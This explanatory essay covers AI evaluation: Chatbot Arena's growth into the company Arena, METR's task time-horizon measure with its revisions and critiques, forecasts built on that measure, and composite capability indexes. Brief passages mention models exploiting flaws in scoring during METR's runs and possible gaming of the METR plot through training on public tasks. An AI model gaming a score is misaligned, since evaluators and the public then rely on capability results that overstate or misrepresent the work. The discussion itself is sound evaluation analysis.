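Chatbot Arena got its own website in September 2024, when LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said it was time for the project to "graduate and stand on its own". McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that in April 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena and promised to stay neutral. The site had about a million visitors a month at the time. In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena, and it now describes its origin as "a PhD research experiment".

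| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | No paid evaluation service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) gives the January valuation and reports that it had tripled in seven months. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo.

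Bucky Moore of Lightspeed Venture Partners, an investor in LMArena, called the record of votes "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" in a statement that LMArena published. Another investor, a16z, wrote that government agencies were already engaging with the company and that regulated industries were piloting private arenas. It hoped that "Arena-tested" would one day serve as a mark of quality. Investors have an interest in promoting the company, but their statements show that ambitions for it had grown far beyond ranking nine chatbots.

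The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service the company launched in September 2025 for businesses, developers and the laboratories that build the models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the revenue passed $100 million a year in June 2026 and that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard. Arena therefore now sells services to companies it also ranks. Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, and theirs did a lot of damage before the 2008 financial crisis.

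No evidence has emerged that paying customers get better ranks. Arena has published the code that calculates its tables and some of the votes, so outsiders can repeat much of the calculation. This safeguard is more than most benchmark companies offer. But the 2025 disputes were about which models get tested and how often the site shows them, and outsiders cannot settle those questions from the code. Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private contests from the data it releases.

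### The ranking in late 2026

According to Arena, the site had more than 10 million monthly users by June 2026, and users had held 700 million conversations and cast 82 million votes. That is over 17,000 times as many votes as in the first table. Most conversations end without a vote, so the ratings reflect the preferences of people who choose to vote.

More votes shrink the margins of error, but people can still prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Two rival indexes rely mainly on questions with checkable answers, so a chatty style doesn't raise a model's score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines benchmark scores into an "Intelligence Index", and Epoch AI fits a statistical model to many benchmarks to produce its "Capabilities Index". Both involve arbitrary choices about which benchmarks to include and how to combine them, and neither measures whether people enjoy using a model.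 A business that wants a chatbot to talk to its customers has good reason to look at the Arena first, but the two indexes are probably a better starting point for one that wants its accounts checked.

Arena has been moving in the same direction as its rivals. The HedgeCo article reports that Arena now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks such as coding and document analysis, and its website has a separate ranking for agents. Alongside the October funding, Arena released an "Alignment Index", meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values in real-world use. People disagree about human values at least as much as about good answers, so Lotfi and colleagues' warning about safety benchmarks applies to this index.

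## Task time horizon, a measure now gaining acceptance

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed measuring how big a job an AI system can finish by how long the job takes a person. Votes for the better answer and exam scores don't show this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. An earlier version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), argued that models mastered each benchmark so quickly that researchers had no common scale for comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, from 2024.

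METR also had a narrower purpose. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), it chose tasks that would indicate whether AI agents (models that use tools and work in many steps) could help with AI research. A laboratory whose models do its research might advance much faster.

### From timed people to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. It pays skilled people to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one, two and four hours, that is two hours, the cube root of their product.) It then runs the model six times on each task and looks for runs in which the model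 exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write it is

log-odds of success = b × (log2 h − log2 t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

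Suppose a model gets twelve attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 12 | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 11 | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 9 | 76% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 3 | 24% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 9% |

The best fit has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a steepness of 0.58. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing by 0.58 gives 2.4, so the 80% horizon is 2.4 halvings below 64 minutes, or about 12 minutes. It would therefore be accurate to say that this model can do hour-long tasks or that it can do twelve-minute tasks, depending on the success rate chosen. The 99% horizon is 16 seconds, far shorter than any task in the example.

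Real models have a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If horizons double every seven months, that gap equals about 17 months of progress.

The shape of the curve also affects the 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explores the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The agent's success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks got longer, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the example, the 80% horizon would be 21 minutes instead of 12.

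### The choices behind the number

METR uses the 50% line partly for statistical convenience, because the data determine the curve's position most precisely near its middle. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

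The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Most benchmark makers report less about their human baselines. The people were new to each project, so METR thinks someone who already knows the code would take less time. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post that applies the method to another set of tasks, notes that people could use language models on some of METR's tasks. That would have made the tasks look shorter.

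Counting only successful attempts also makes tasks look shorter. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after eight, METR records two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and found that the models' horizons were 28% to 47% longer. It also found that an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

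Measuring a time horizon also requires deciding what counts as a single task. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. It reserves long horizons for work like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals the next.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people makes very different jobs comparable in what *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* calls a "common currency". The paper takes the strikingly clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also notes that AI systems fail at some simple spatial puzzles but quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time. Although human time is a ratio scale, a task that takes people twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard for a machine.

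Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a person. They did not assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

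Models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the tasks may account for some of the apparent acceleration in those years. But they can't explain everything, because horizons also grew quickly in a range where difficulty does rise with time. By METR's revised figures, horizons doubled about every four months, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

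### The doubling time and its revision

Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR compared this exponential trend with linear growth and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and both fitted much worse. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had not slowed, so the data could not show where it would level off. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they don't establish how far into the future the trend can be extended.

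In January 2026 METR altered 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with their 95% intervals.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
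| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The models were the same, but the older ones now looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Over the whole period it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old figures.

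METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and called this a natural result of updating a collection without a rigid rule for selecting tasks. The new figures generally fell within the old intervals, but the change in tasks had shortened the recent doubling time by about a fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, called the faster progress the most relevant news and said the new rate suggested artificial general intelligence in about three years.

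Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the trend line moves up without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out and asked METR for the data to check.

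### When models outgrow the tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the middle of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If horizons double every four months, the two ends of the interval are nearly 15 months of progress apart.

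The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated" a month after its release. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Because so few hard tasks remain, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Excluding the 15% of tasks that are public barely changed most models' 50% horizons but cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. METR attributed this to seemingly legitimate high scores on one group of tasks. It also suggested that errors in the task lengths might inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, although it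 could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

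METR is also trying a different kind of measure. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method doesn't require tasks that no model can finish, and it measures people and AI working together, which is how most researchers now work. But the pilot used only one task, and it compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps a person who would otherwise work alone.

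### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day. Its first study found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and a later one found that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

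The narrow range of tasks drew criticism from the start. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR responded by applying the method to other fields, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data were often less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's time horizon applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured.

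Other researchers have since used the same unit for different tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a language model's estimates of how long tasks take humans, puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds a horizon of about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5 when they don't write out any reasoning. Readers need to know the set of tasks to interpret a horizon, just as they need to know the text to interpret a perplexity.

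In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the most direct attack on the use of METR's chart. Using data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI, he compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time in that work with the lengths the METR trend would predict. His projection for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which he calculated to be 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When he matched the models more closely, the ratios were still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

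These ratios compare company data with an extrapolation, since METR had no reliable measurements of its own in that range. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in real work are impossible. If one request in five can't succeed, no worker reaches 80%, and we learn little about ability from the horizon. His evidence on growth is more damaging to the forecasts, though it covers only four months at one company. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon at 80% grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. A longer doubling time would delay the predicted dates by more and more, whereas a constant gap would delay them by a fixed amount.

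The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier and now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but nobody has shown how to turn such ratings into a doubling time.

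### Forecasts that extend the line

Measuring the time horizon in hours leads people to ask when it will reach a month. Kwa and colleagues estimated that, if their results applied to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made a similar calculation for 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so reaching it would take 8.6 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that is four years. At 89 days, the recent rate after METR's revision, it is just over two. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on which years one uses to fit the trend as on GPT-5's performance.

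"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, assumed that doublings of the time horizon would speed up. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, compared with ten at a steady four-month pace. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* noticed that the scenario's curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, and one took GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against it.

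By early 2026, forecasts were instead proving too low. In January, Cotra guessed that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still considered the January forecast much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. These forecasts relied on METR's horizons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. It listed METR's revised tasks among the reasons and called the trend in horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines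 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The project's November forecast is much more dramatic, and it hardly uses time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They relied most on METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues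 translate into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI.

From there they extend trends in the models' research judgement, in staff's reports of how much AI helps them, and in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. None of these simpler methods extends METR's time-horizon trend, and most give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also run their older model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of the speed-up. That model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so the measure may still influence the result indirectly.

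So the forecasters went from relying on METR's chart to relying on METR's judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check. METR publishes the code and much of the data behind its time horizons, and ErnestScribbler and others have recalculated the horizons. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and did. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Relying on this assessment is, in Porter's terms, closer to trusting an expert than to trusting a public procedure.

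### Headlines and risk reports

Journalists have taken up the chart more readily than its caveats. Faisal calls it the most famous chart in AI, and his headline about "a Week's Worth of Human Work" mentions neither the 50% success rate nor the kind of task, although it adds that AI still fails at judgement. Both his article and Newsroom America's state that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven, and four was only a possible recent rate. MIT Technology Review said that people often misinterpreted the chart because its measures were complex. METR's page explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can work alone for two hours, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

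Companies use METR's tests to judge how risky a model is, but they don't always use the time horizon. In an evaluation summarized in Anthropic's safety report on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials evidently value its expertise, but this doesn't show that they base decisions on time horizons.

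METR depends on the companies for access to models and free use of them, so it is less independent than the standards office that scored DARPA's speech tests. The companies also benefit from a high horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. The topics were public, so a company could train on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown that any company did this, and METR's check on public tasks found no sign of it for most models.

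The time horizon is about halfway to becoming an established convention. Reporters and investors' newsletters quote it without explaining it, and forecasters who didn't help design it have built models on it. But critics still dispute the measure itself, and METR keeps changing the tasks and warning people about the results.

### Composite indexes

A composite index avoids some of these problems by drawing on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of a contest between them:

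log-odds of the score = slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)

A computer estimates all three quantities from a large table of scores. Epoch AI's researchers choose the benchmarks and the formula, and the fit determines how much each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, chooses both the tests in its Intelligence Index and their weights. Fitting the weights leaves less room for favouritism, but it can't correct a poor choice of benchmarks. If most of them test mathematics and code, the common factor will be mostly skill at those subjects, much as Spearman's *g* depended on the tasks he had chosen.

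An index like the ECI can stay in use after models master one of its benchmarks, because researchers can add a harder one, provided that some models have been tested on both. But a point on the ECI has no meaning by itself, which is probably why forecasters convert scores into hours. They fit a line to the models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon, then use it to estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours came from such a conversion. It looks like a measurement in human time, but nobody timed a person on any of the tasks the model did.

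The unit also matters when people claim that progress is accelerating. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR based this figure on Anthropic's own composite index, the AECI. To say that scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before, one has to assume that each point represents the same amount of progress. For example, a model series that doubles its time horizon every four months shows steady progress on a logarithmic scale but exponential growth in hours.

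High composite scores also don't show whether a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models in the title had the highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
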